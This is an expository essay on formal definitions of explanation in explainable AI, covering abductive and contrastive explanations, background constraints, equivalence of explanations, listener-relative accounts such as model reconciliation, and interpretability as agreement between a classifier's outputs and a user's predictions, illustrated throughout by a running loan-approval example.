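### What solvers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Worst-case results don't determine how long a particular explanation takes to compute. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explained outputs of an image classifier with about 17 million parameters and 230,000 on-or-off units. Earlier methods had struggled to go beyond networks with tens of such units.

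The explanations were long, though. For three handwritten digits, the standard method returned an average of 452 out of 784 pixels and took about four hours per image. The solver had 60 seconds for each check, and the method kept the pixel if time ran out. The solver found no counterexamples, so it isn't known whether any of the pixels in these explanations were necessary.

De Palma and colleagues responded by changing the definition. They divide the pixels into those the solver has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it couldn't decide. They also let the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The average total hardly changed, at 457 pixels, but the solver now found counterexamples for 207 of them. In one example, these pixels showed a recognisable way of turning one digit into another. The time also fell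 to about 74 minutes.

Another way to save time is to accept explanations that may contain superfluous features. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel could help any other class overtake the winning one. They can then drop many pixels together, as long as the limits add up to less than the winning class's lead. This avoids the problem with Ben's record, because the sum covers joint changes. For one network that recognises traffic signs, their method returned 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, the leading exact method, returned 338 in 185 seconds. For another traffic-sign network, their method was faster than VeriX+ but returned more features, 333 against 313. They also applied it to a small version of ResNet, a widely used design for image networks.

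All these guarantees hold only for inputs close to the original image. For the digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation of why an image was classified as a 7 therefore covers only images that share the pixels in the explanation and also look fairly similar to the original.

Researchers have also continued the 2018 approach of rewriting the whole classifier before explaining its decisions. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) applies it to tree ensembles, and the method handled at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) extends it to classifiers with more than two classes. None of these methods comes close to handling networks with billions of parameters, which attract most of the demand for explanations.

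### Impossible applicants

Abductive explanations can be longer than people need because their guarantee covers every input, including inputs that could never occur. Suppose everyone without heavy debt has a steady income, as is true of Ana, Ben and Cara. The guarantee for {¬d} fails only for an applicant without heavy debt who has neither a steady income nor a guarantor, and no such applicant exists. If the solver were given this constraint, it could shorten Ana's explanation to {¬d}.

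Yu and colleagues add such background knowledge as a formula φ and count only the inputs that make φ true. They prove that for every abductive explanation without φ, there is one with φ that is the same or shorter. The opposite holds for contrastive explanations, where each one with φ contains one without it. In their example, a classifier predicts a low income for a man whose record lists him as separated and "not in family". Changing "separated" to "married" would alter the prediction, so {Status} is a contrastive explanation. But if every man listed as "not in family" is separated, the changed record is impossible. Both entries would have to change, which makes the explanation longer but more realistic.

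To get the background knowledge, a program searched the data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". The researchers tested the method with decision lists, ensembles of trees and simplified neural networks on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, including two on incomes and loans. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations before and after adding the rules.

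| Data | Classifier | Abductive, before | Abductive, after | Contrastive, before | Contrastive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Incomes | tree ensemble | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Incomes | neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Loans | decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Loans | tree ensemble | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
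| Loans | neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

In the most extreme case, an abductive explanation shrank from 17 features to 2. (The same checks also exposed errors in popular methods such as LIME and SHAP.)

The rules come from data and may be wrong. They were about 99% accurate on average on data that the program hadn't used, but that doesn't prove they always hold. If a debt-free applicant has neither an income nor a guarantor, the guarantee for {¬d} fails. Yu and colleagues provide an algorithm that lists the rules each explanation relied on, so that people can reject an explanation if they doubt its rules.

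*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that background knowledge can also produce explanations that have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Suppose Ben owns his home and every homeowner has a guarantor. "Ben owns his home" then guarantees his approval, although the classifier doesn't use home ownership. In a worse example, the classifier uses only one feature, which is "yes" exactly when at least half of the others are. With 21 features, an applicant who has "yes" for all of them has 184,756 abductive explanations that don't mention the feature the classifier uses and only one that does.

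They solve this by comparing which inputs each explanation covers. Every homeowner has a guarantor, but some people with guarantors don't own homes, so {g} covers more applicants and replaces the explanation about Ben's home. But checking an explanation becomes harder, going from coNP-complete to Π₂ᴾ-complete.

Checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs takes much less computation. It can be done in polynomial time, even if nobody can see inside the classifier. With the three known applicants as the sample, Ana's explanation would be {¬d}, whether or not the background knowledge is true. Sample-based explanations can also contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that labels a mouse a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations apply to a platypus, which feeds its young milk and lays eggs, but they imply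 opposite labels.

### Guarantees with exceptions

Researchers have also tried to shorten explanations by weakening the guarantee. In a probabilistic version, fixing the chosen values only has to preserve the output with probability at least δ. If all eight combinations of income, debt and guarantor are equally likely, {s} preserves Ana's approval with probability 3/4, so it is an explanation at δ = 0.7. But the classifier refused Cara, who also has a steady income, so Ana may reasonably doubt that {s} explains her approval.

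Minimal sets also become harder to find. {¬d} preserves the approval with probability 3/4, but adding the true fact ¬g lowers this to 1/2. Because adding facts can now weaken the guarantee, one pass of the deletion algorithm is no longer enough. With δ = 0.7 again, suppose the program starts with {s, ¬d, ¬g}. Dropping s leaves a probability of 1/2, so the program restores it. The same happens with ¬d. Dropping ¬g works, and the program stops at {s, ¬d}, although either fact would be enough by itself. A second pass would fix this case, but no fast method works in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, where the strict version is easy.

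They also found that the difficulty disappears if one averages over all inputs and asks which features determine the classifier's outputs in general, because adding features can then no longer lower the probability. One can then find a minimal set in polynomial time for decision trees, and for any classifier if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. In the loan example, two random applicants who agree on whether they have a guarantor get the same decision with probability 13/16, so {g} is a global explanation of the classifier at δ = 0.8. This might interest a regulator, but it is of little use to Ana, who was approved without a guarantor.

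### Only the given features

Abductive and contrastive explanations can mention only the features that the classifier receives. This works well for loan applications, where people already have words for the features. For images, the features are pixels, and a list of 452 pixels can't express that a digit has a closed loop. Solving the entailment problem faster doesn't help. Someone would have to supply a vocabulary with a word for "loop" and show that it matches what the network does, which is the hard part of extracting rules from continuous networks.

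### What the conditions add

An abductive explanation is a set of sentences in the signature, so it satisfies the 2023 definition by Barbiero and colleagues as long as an explainer returns it. Abductive explanations also require entailment, minimality and a fixed class of inputs, which the definition does not.

To explain Ana's approval, the set {s, ¬d} must entail a when combined with the approval rule and any background knowledge. The set must also be minimal, so it leaves out anything the entailment doesn't need, such as Ana's lack of a guarantor or her star sign. The entailment has to hold for every input in a given class, so what counts as an explanation depends on that class. {¬d} isn't an explanation of Ana's approval if all eight combinations are possible, but it is one if everybody without heavy debt has an income. A bank that sends her {¬d} therefore has to specify which applicants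 it counted as possible before anyone can check the claim.

The definition also allows only feature values to explain and only the classifier's output to be explained, so Ana's approval can't explain her income. This doesn't solve the flagpole problem for explanations in general, but the direction of explanation is known in advance for a classifier because it computes its output from its inputs.

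## When do two sets of sentences give the same explanation?

Suppose the bank's system explains Ana's approval with {s, ¬d}, and an auditor's program, run on the same file, returns {s ∧ ¬d}. Barbiero and colleagues define an explanation as a set of sentences, and two sets are identical only if they have the same members. The bank's set has two members and the auditor's has one, so under a literal reading of the definition they are different explanations, even though most people would say that the two systems agree. A regulator who wants to check whether the bank told her and Ana the same thing needs a better rule.

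### Same sentences or same consequences?

The literal rule even counts {s ∧ ¬d} and {¬d ∧ s} as different explanations. For theories, logicians standardly avoid this problem by closing each set under entailment and comparing the results. Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, calls the choice between different axioms for one theory, in one language, a superficial difference. Once both sets are closed, the bank's and the auditor's count as one explanation because they entail the same sentences.

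Unfortunately, so do these two:

{s, ¬d, (s ∧ ¬d) → a}

{s ∧ ¬d ∧ a}

Ana's and Ben's structures satisfy both sets, and no other structure satisfies either, so the sets have the same closure. But the first set contains a rule and the two facts it applies to, while the second only lists three facts, one of which is the decision. The second set entails the rule, but only because an if-then sentence is true whenever its "then" part is true.

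Part of the trouble comes from using only four propositional letters. In first-order logic, the rule covers every applicant, and facts about Ana alone don't entail it, so the two sets have different closures. But adding A(ana) to the set containing Ana's two facts and the general rule doesn't change its closure, so comparing closures still can't distinguish the set with A(ana) from the set without it. A closed theory that entails the decision also contains it, so all such theories are circular by the earlier test, which asked whether any single member entails the decision. Minimality also stops making sense, since a closed theory has many superfluous members, such as s ∨ g.

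The direction of explanation also disappears. Compare

{a ↔ (s ∧ ¬d) ∨ g, s, ¬d, ¬g}

{a ↔ (s ∧ ¬d) ∨ g, a, ¬g}

The first set lets us derive Ana's approval from her circumstances. The second lets us derive her steady income from her approval, which repeats the flagpole problem. Ana's structure is the only one that satisfies either set, so their closures are identical. If explanations are closed theories, the two sets therefore give the same explanation.

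Barbiero and colleagues don't choose between the two rules. Their definition implies the literal one, but when they compare XAI methods, they call explanations "equivalent" in a much looser sense.

### Proofs and arguments

What the sets leave out is how the sentences work together. A proof records this. The proof systems that Barbiero and colleagues count as syntactic explainers, such as natural deduction, produce proofs, which are more than sets of sentences. Here is one for Ana:

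| Step | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | premise |
| 2 | ¬d | premise |
| 3 | (s ∧ ¬d) → a | premise |
| 4 | s ∧ ¬d | from 1 and 2 |
| 5 | a | from 3 and 4 |

The proof from {s ∧ ¬d ∧ a} has only two steps, assuming the whole sentence and then inferring its last conjunct, a. The two proofs are clearly different, although their premises are logically equivalent. If we kept only the set of sentences in the table, we could not tell that a was the conclusion rather than another premise.

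The framework could accommodate proofs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proof-oriented logicians have long criticised institution theory for leaning towards semantics, and in 1989 José Meseguer extended institutions to include proofs. Definition 4.3 doesn't use this extension.

However, comparing proofs can be too strict, as the literal rule is. Swapping steps 1 and 2 gives a different proof, and so does adding a pointless detour, such as splitting step 4 into its two halves and joining them again. In the 1960s the logician Dag Prawitz showed how to remove such detours from natural deduction proofs, but a simpler test is probably enough for a loan decision. We can divide each explanation into rules, particular facts and a conclusion, and count two explanations as the same if each part of one is logically equivalent to the matching part of the other. This is a small extension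 of Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, which pairs a theory with a statement of particular facts.

The bank and the auditor then agree, because {s, ¬d} and {s ∧ ¬d} are equivalent statements of the facts. The set {s ∧ ¬d ∧ a} differs from the explanation with a rule because its first part is empty. The two inferences about approval and income differ in their conclusions. The drawback is that intermediate steps no longer count, so two mathematicians who prove a theorem from the same axioms using completely different ideas would give the same explanation, which seems wrong. In Ana's proof, the only intermediate step joins two facts with "and", so ignoring it loses very little.

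### Heat maps and bar charts

So far both explanations have used the same vocabulary. XAI methods usually don't share one, and Barbiero and colleagues use two well-known methods to show how their framework handles this. Their sentence for a Grad-CAM heat map, which lists the salient pixels, has this form in symbols:

S(p₁) ∧ S(p₂) ∧ …

LIME's output is a bar chart with one bar per feature. Its sentence says of each important feature that it is relevant:

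R(f₁) ∧ R(f₂) ∧ …

They argue that heat maps and charts have the same expressive power if there are as many pixels as features. Replacing S with R and each pixel's name with a feature's name turns any heat map into an equivalent chart, and the reverse replacement turns any chart into an equivalent heat map. User studies that compare the two would then measure how well people read the displays, not how much the explanations can express.

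Someone could show Ana her three feature scores as bars, as shaded squares or as a list, and the content would be the same each time. If she understood the bars best, we would have learned about the display rather than the content. An experiment that gives one group Grad-CAM's heat maps and another group LIME's charts changes the algorithm, the vocabulary and the display all at once, so a difference between the groups doesn't show which explanation had the more useful content. Conversely, two heat maps in the same colours can look alike while one shows gradients and the other shows the weights of a fitted linear function. Writing both outputs in a formal vocabulary is a sensible way to compare their content separately from their display.

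The claim of equal power also holds for the sentences as written, because renaming is reversible. But the sentences contain much less information than the outputs they came from. Suppose one method scores Ana's income at 0.45, her lack of debt at 0.40 and her lack of a guarantor at 0.01, while another gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.01. If every score above 0.05 counts as relevant, both methods yield the same sentence, "income is relevant and debt is relevant". The sentence doesn't show that the first method treats the two facts as nearly equal while the second treats debt as almost negligible. It also omits the sign of each score, so it doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against her.

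Moving from sentences to structures doesn't restore the numerical scores. Barbiero and colleagues describe S as representing each pixel's degree of saliency, and they offer the coloured picture as the semantic explanation. But in first-order logic a predicate is either true or false of an object, so a structure for their signature is a black-and-white picture, not a heat map with shades. This is easy to fix by adding numbers and a function symbol w to the signature and writing w(income) = 0.45. Renaming then preserves the scores as well. The defect lies in the examples rather than the definition, but it means that the equality they demonstrate holds between two simplified formats, not between Grad-CAM and LIME as people use them.

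The condition for equal power is also too weak. Barbiero and colleagues say the result holds whenever there is an arity-preserving map between the signatures, meaning one that sends each symbol to a symbol taking the same number of arguments. But the map must also be reversible. For example, LIME usually explains an image using patches of neighbouring pixels as features. Sending every pixel to its patch preserves arity, but it turns "this pixel is salient and its neighbour isn't" into a contradiction if both pixels lie in one patch.

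Even a reversible map may be a bad translation. It only has to preserve arity, so it could send "is salient" to "is irrelevant", or the name for Ana's income to the name for her guarantor. The Satisfaction Condition would still hold, because it relates a translated sentence only to the matching structure. If S(p₇) is true in Grad-CAM's saliency map, then R(f₇) is true in the same saliency map with new labels. One has to run LIME to find out whether R(f₇) is also true of LIME's chart for the same image. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods differ in their structures and algorithms, so they aren't claiming that the outputs agree, but a reader might easily take "equivalent" to mean that they do.

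### Sentences or structures?

The September 2023 definition allows an explanation to be a structure instead of a set of sentences. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over the same choice for scientific theories. On the syntactic view, a theory is a set of axioms in a formal language. From the 1960s onwards, many philosophers preferred the semantic view, on which a theory is a class of structures. Van Fraassen became one of its best-known defenders.

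Much of the appeal of the semantic view was that it didn't tie theories to a particular language. Lutz (2015), in *What Was the Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science About?*, quotes Frederick Suppe's example of quantum theory, which physicists can formulate as wave mechanics or as matrix mechanics. Suppe concluded that a theory can't be its sentences, since these formulations use different sentences to state the same theory. Halvorson points out that the structures are different too, because a matrix algebra isn't isomorphic to a space of wavefunctions, meaning that no one-to-one matching between them preserves all the structure.

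His main argument is that the semantic view gets the identity of theories wrong in both directions. Lutz gives a short version of one of his examples, which also works for loans:

T: There is exactly one applicant.

T′: There is exactly one applicant, and if that applicant has a guarantor, the classifier approves them.

T allows four cases, since the applicant may have a guarantor or not and may be approved or refused. T′ rules out the case where an applicant with a guarantor is refused. A view free of language seems to require removing the labels, so that a structure shows only two properties and whether the applicant has each. "Guarantor but refused" and "approved without a guarantor" then look the same, with one property present and one absent. T′ allows the second of these cases, so every unlabelled structure that fits T also fits T′. The theories are therefore indistinguishable on the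 semantic view, although only T′ contains a claim about the classifier.

The opposite error is to separate theories that are the same. *The semantic view, if plausible, is syntactic* (Halvorson, 2013) gives the example of the theory of groups, which describes operations such as the addition of whole numbers. One can state the theory with a symbol for the operation alone, or add a symbol for the neutral element (zero, for addition), for inverses, or for both. Mathematicians regard these as four ways of writing one theory, because the extra symbols can be defined from the operation. But the structures that satisfy the four versions have different parts, so each version has a different class of structures.

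Clark Glymour had replied that structures in logic come with labels, and that the examples no longer work once the labels are included. Halvorson agreed, but thought this conceded the argument, because a semantic view that needs a vocabulary for its labels is a syntactic view. In 2014 van Fraassen answered in *One or Two Gentle Remarks about Hans Halvorson's Critique* that he had never wanted to banish language, which he called "a trivially absurd idea". He also objected that Halvorson treated a theory as a bare class of structures and ignored how they represent the world, which Lutz compares to treating the Mona Lisa as a piece of wood.

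Lutz doesn't think representation saves the unlabelled view, because van Fraassen's test of whether a theory fits the observations relies on the same matching of structures and so has the same confusion. He does find that labels can be dropped if the properties are kept in a fixed order. Ana's structure could be the row (yes, no, no, approve), and we could compare it with Cara's row without naming the columns. But the position in the row then serves as a label, so Lutz concludes that the supposed independence from language is an illusion. *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories*, a more recent preprint, also argues that the two views distinguish theories equally well.

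Explanations seem to depend on a language, even when they contain no words. A heat map explains something about an image only because each square's position matches a pixel. Shuffling the squares would make the map useless, even though the amounts of red and blue would stay the same.

A semantic explanation also has a problem that theories don't, because it is a single structure rather than a class of structures. Ana's structure satisfies {s, ¬d}, but it also satisfies {s}, {¬g} and {a}, so it doesn't show which facts about her are the explanation. The class of all structures that satisfy {s, ¬d} would be better. But in a language with finitely many letters, this class contains exactly the same information as the closed theory, so comparing classes, like comparing closed theories, can't distinguish a rule and its application from a list of facts.

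### Equivalence across vocabularies

Glymour had also proposed a formal criterion, definitional equivalence, for when theories in different languages are equivalent. Two theories meet it if we can define each theory's vocabulary in terms of the other's so that, once we add the definitions, the two theories entail the same sentences. Quine proposed a rival criterion in 1975, which Barrett and Halvorson find unsatisfactory in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*.

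Suppose the bank records heavy debt as d, while the auditor uses n for "no heavy debt":

{s, ¬d} with the definition n ↔ ¬d

{s, n} with the definition d ↔ ¬n

Both lines entail the same sentences, so the bank and the auditor have given equivalent explanations. The signature morphisms of propositional logic can't produce this result, because they send letters to letters and d has to become ¬n, a compound sentence. Definitional equivalence is therefore a better standard than renaming for comparing explanations, at least when people divide up the facts differently.

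Definitional equivalence can also count far too many sets of sentences as the same. In *Structure and Equivalence*, Dewar considers three theories of a world with exactly one object: everything is P, nothing is P, and everything is Q. The first and second are each equivalent to the third, because we can define P as Q for the first and as not-Q for the second. But the first and second contradict each other. This problem especially affects explanations that consist only of particular facts. In a vocabulary with just the letters s and d, Ana's {s, ¬d} is definitionally equivalent to {r}, where r means "it is raining", because we can define r as s in the first set, and s as r and d as ¬r in the second.

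The explanation about the weather doesn't restate Ana's explanation, because those definitions get the meanings wrong. The bank and the auditor therefore have to agree on what their letters stand for before they compare explanations. They can then translate by meaning and apply the three-part test to the rules, the facts and the conclusion. If they don't agree on meanings first, meeting the formal criterion shows only that some translation would make the explanations match.

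## Must an explanation be understood by someone?

The regulator could establish that the bank and the auditor gave the same explanation even if Ana couldn't follow either version. The 2023 definition of an explanation doesn't mention a reader, but in the April version Barbiero and colleagues added a separate definition of understanding (Definition 3.15). An agent can understand an explanation if there is at least one signature morphism from the explanation's vocabulary to the agent's own. If the morphism covers only part of the explanation's vocabulary, the agent understands the explanation partially.

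Vocabulary does matter, since an applicant who has never met the word "guarantor" can't make much of a letter that relies on it. But in propositional logic a signature morphism can be any function between sets of letters, so one exists as soon as the agent has a single letter. Take an agent whose whole vocabulary is p. Sending every letter of the loan signature to p turns the rule (s ∧ ¬d) → a into

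(p ∧ ¬p) → p

which is true in every structure and so says nothing. Ana's explanation {s, ¬d} becomes {p, ¬p}, which is true in none. By Definition 3.15 this agent can understand both, along with everything else anyone could write in propositional logic. The only agent who can fail to understand is one with no letters at all.

First-order logic is slightly stricter, because a predicate must be mapped to a predicate, but this doesn't help much. An agent with the predicate "is a fish" and the name "Rex" can understand every Grad-CAM heat map by mapping the sentence for each salient pixel to "Rex is a fish".

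Forbidding translations that merge letters would exclude the agent that has only the letter p, but not an agent whose four letters are about the weather. Requiring the translation to preserve meaning would be too strict, because the auditor who writes n for "no heavy debt" has no single letter for d and so would count as not understanding it. In September, Barbiero and colleagues left "understandability" to future work.

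### What the listener already believes

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in *A pragmatic approach to explanations* (1980) that whether something is an explanation depends on more than its sentences. He evaluates explanations relative to a "knowledge situation", roughly what a particular person knows and believes. The explanans has to raise the explanandum's standing in that person's beliefs, and not trivially.

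People usually ask for an explanation of something they already know. If the clerk at the bank is certain that the classifier approved Ana, no explanation can make her more certain. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) describes the 1988 version of Gärdenfors's solution to this problem, which evaluates the explanation in a *contracted* belief state. This state leaves out the belief in the explanandum but keeps as many of the other beliefs as possible, and the explanation must make the explanandum more probable there. If someone is surprised that David has flu, "David was playing with Sara, who also has the flu" passes this test.

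Suppose the clerk knows the approval rule and, in her contracted state, considers all eight combinations of income, debt and guarantor equally likely.

| What the clerk learns about Ana | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5/8 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 |
| steady income | 3/4 |
| no heavy debt | 3/4 |
| steady income and no heavy debt | 1 |

The missing guarantor lowers the probability, so it can't explain the approval to her. A steady income raises the probability and counts as an explanation by itself, although a weaker one than both facts together. If she already knew about the income, it would no longer count, because Gärdenfors requires an explanation to be something the person isn't yet certain of.

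This seems right about what is worth telling the clerk, but less right about what explains the decision. If one fact raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. Learning that the classifier approved Ana raises the probability that she has a steady income from 1/2 to 3/5, so the approval could count as explaining her income to someone surprised by it. And if the clerk wrongly believes that the bank favours people born under Leo, Ana's star sign raises the probability of approval for the clerk and passes the test. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl also make explanation relative to what someone knows, but they require a cause, which rules out explaining the income by the approval. They also object that Gärdenfors doesn't consider how probable the explanation was to begin with.

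### Adding to what someone knows

Researchers in AI planning, who build systems that work out sequences of actions, had a more practical reason to consider the listener. Their systems often produce plans that look wrong to users who have a different picture of the task. Their remedy is *model reconciliation*, where a "model" is someone's picture of the task. The system finds the differences that matter between its model and the user's, and reports them to the user.

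Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, put this into logic. The system has a knowledge base KBₐ, a set of sentences that entails the explanandum φ. The listener has another, KBₕ, which doesn't. An explanation is a set of sentences ε, drawn from the two knowledge bases, such that

KBₕ ∪ ε ⊨ φ

and the system looks for an ε that adds as few new sentences as possible to what the listener has.

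Suppose Cara finds a guarantor, applies again and gets the loan. The system's knowledge base contains s, d and g, which are now all true of her, and the two rules (s ∧ ¬d) → a and g → a. A loan officer has read her file but has never heard of the guarantor rule, so his knowledge base is

{s, d, g, (s ∧ ¬d) → a}

It doesn't entail a, because the only rule he knows doesn't apply to someone in heavy debt. Adding g → a is enough. He doesn't need to hear that Cara has a guarantor, although that fact is part of the reasoning. Other people need a different explanation.

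| Listener | The system adds | The listener gives up |
|---|---|---|
| knows both rules, but not that Cara has a guarantor | g | nothing |
| has read the file, but doesn't know the guarantor rule | g → a | nothing |
| knows nothing about the case | g, g → a | nothing |
| has read the file and believes that heavy debt always means refusal | g → a | d → ¬a |

The listener in the last row knows that Cara has both a guarantor and heavy debt. If they add g → a and keep d → ¬a, their beliefs entail both a and ¬a. To avoid such contradictions, *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a pair, the sentences to add and the sentences to retract. However, the formal definition doesn't require consistency, so read literally it would let the listener hold both g → a and d → ¬a. The definition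 of an update in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) does require consistency.

The 2024 paper defines a *monolithic* explanation, which ignores the listener, as a minimal subset of the system's knowledge base that entails the explanandum. In Cara's case it is {g, g → a}, whoever asks. The definition with a listener gives the same explanation for someone who knows nothing, so the monolithic explanation is a special case.

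Vasileiou and colleagues note that the basic approach assumes that the system's knowledge base is correct, that the system knows the listener's knowledge base (or has a fair approximation from past conversations), and that nothing in either is uncertain. Their 2024 paper relaxes the last assumption by giving each of the listener's beliefs a weight. The probability of a structure is proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the sentences it makes true. If the listener in the last row is certain of the file but holds "heavy debt always means refusal" with weight 1, the probability of approval is 1/(1 + *e*), or about 27%. If they also come to accept g → a with weight 2, it rises to about 73%. They still hold the old belief, but the new one outweighs it. The aim is to raise the explanandum's probability for the listener while making a conflict with their other beliefs less likely, which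 is close to Gärdenfors's idea.

Model reconciliation improves on both earlier ideas by keeping explanations as sets of sentences and specifying exactly what a given person is missing. But it assumes that the person draws every conclusion that follows from what they know. The axioms of geometry entail Pythagoras's theorem, so by this definition nobody could explain the theorem to someone who knows the axioms.

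### Audience, purpose and understanding

Two recent definitions rely less on formal logic and mention the audience explicitly. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation of a system as a representation of it in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. This definition doesn't require the audience to understand the explanation. Understanding enters in their next definition, which calls a system *explainable* if some explanation of it is accurate, is in a language the audience understands, and meets its purpose. A bank could therefore give Ana an explanation that is false or in a language she doesn't understand, and it would still be an explanation, but it wouldn't show that the classifier is explainable.

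They also split each explanation into a hypothesis and the evidence for it, so that different readers can use different parts. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down, while a pharmacologist checks the clinical trials. For Ana, the hypothesis might be "anyone with a steady income and no heavy debt gets the loan", and the evidence would be a solver's proof that no counterexample exists. She can read the hypothesis and leave the proof to the regulator. On this view, a list of feature scores is part of an explanation only when someone makes a claim about the classifier that the scores support.

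Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, go further and make understanding part of the definition. They compare four earlier definitions from software engineering. Köhl and colleagues required an explanation to make any representative of a target group understand the explanandum, while Chazette asked only that it contribute to the addressee's understanding. Leue and colleagues combine the two, defining an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a representative's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. The representative has the group's typical background knowledge and abilities, so the bank can write for a typical applicant without testing Ana's understanding.

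The definition sets a low bar by requiring only that an explanation "contributes" to understanding. A dictionary entry for "guarantor" would count as an explanation of the decision because it would contribute to the applicant's understanding of it. The definition also leaves "understanding" unexplained, which was already a problem for Palacio and colleagues in 2021. Nor does it exclude errors, as Leue and colleagues themselves noticed after working through a case study, and they propose adding correctness as a requirement.

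### Reasoning to the same result

In 2025, Barbiero and a partly different group of co-authors returned to the user, this time asking what makes a system *interpretable*. Their test is whether a user can forecast its outputs. In the example from Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. When he turns the wheel to 6, the display shows 1 and he is too hot to sleep. When he turns it to 4, the display shows 2 and he is comfortable. He can predict his comfort from the wheel position by using the display, or by thinking of 6 as "high heat" and 4 as "medium heat". Both methods give the same answer, so he has understood the thermostat well enough to use it.

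They call this agreement *inference equivariance*. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define it with a square diagram. The top left corner is an input in the classifier's terms. One path goes right and then down: the classifier computes its output, and a translation τ puts that output into the user's terms. The other path goes down and then right: τ translates the input, and the user reasons from it to an output. The classifier m is interpretable for a user h if both paths end in the same place for every input x:

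τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Suppose the loan classifier codes income, debt and guarantor as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Ana has guessed from the three known cases that it approves everyone without heavy debt and no one else.

| Income, debt, guarantor | Classifier decides, then translate | Translate, then Ana decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (Ana) | approve | approve |
| 1, 0, 1 (Ben) | approve | approve |
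| 1, 1, 0 (Cara's first application) | refuse | refuse |
| 0, 0, 1 | approve | approve |
| 0, 1, 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0, 0, 0 | refuse | approve |
| 0, 1, 1 | approve | refuse |
| 1, 1, 1 (Cara's second application) | approve | refuse |

The paths agree for all three original applications and for five of the eight possible inputs. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the classifier is partially interpretable for Ana. If she learned the approval rule, the classifier would become fully interpretable for her.

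They also point out that "in principle, any function is interpretable", because one only needs some translation and some user that make the paths agree. The agent with the single letter p raised the same problem. If every output is translated as "a decision", a user who always expects a decision will forecast every classifier perfectly. This time they require the translation to be sound, which means that a sentence and its translation must be true of the same objects. The requirement uses pairs of sentences and objects that fit each other, a notion already in the appendix of the April 2023 version. "Red" can become the Latin "rubrum", but not "unum", which means "one". Likewise, s is true of all three original applicants and d only of Cara, so no sound translation can send both to p. Definition 3.15 lacks this condition and would have been much better with it.

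The test requires comparing 2ⁿ inputs for *n* yes-or-no features, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that checking them naively is intractable. Their example is an image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels, which has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs. This is far fewer than the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, though they say it is more. Even so, a computer that compared a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years. They propose checking fewer, more meaningful variables that keep everything relevant to the decision, which works if a classifier has such variables and someone can identify them.

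Agreement also doesn't guarantee understanding. Ana could memorise the table and predict every decision without knowing the rule. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) now treat the ability to predict outputs as essential "but not enough", and they add conditions. One is that the system must have a form the user can reason about, so a user who can only think in linear terms needs a linear system. They also list the 2024 conference version of the categorical framework, which Barbiero and Giannini helped write, among the work that provides no formal way to verify interpretability.

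In their later work, Barbiero and colleagues still distinguish being an explanation from being intelligible to someone. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* treats an explanation as a selection from the full table of what the system does, and they allow that an explanation might not be interpretable.

### Can people reason with formal sentences?

Whether formal sentences help anyone is an empirical question, but researchers who favour them have rarely tested it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers claiming that temporal logic specifications are interpretable or explainable, and found 25. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

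One experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must hold throughout a period of time or at some point within it. For instance, the first part of one published formula requires a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. In the experiment, 62 adults each judged 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case showed a starting position and a specification of how the blue team would move, written as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether no plan could meet it or some plan would lose.

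On average the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would expect to do slightly better. Many participants did lean toward answering "valid", and they were mostly right about valid specifications but mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Participants did not do significantly better with the English text or the trees than with the formulas, even though they preferred the text. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

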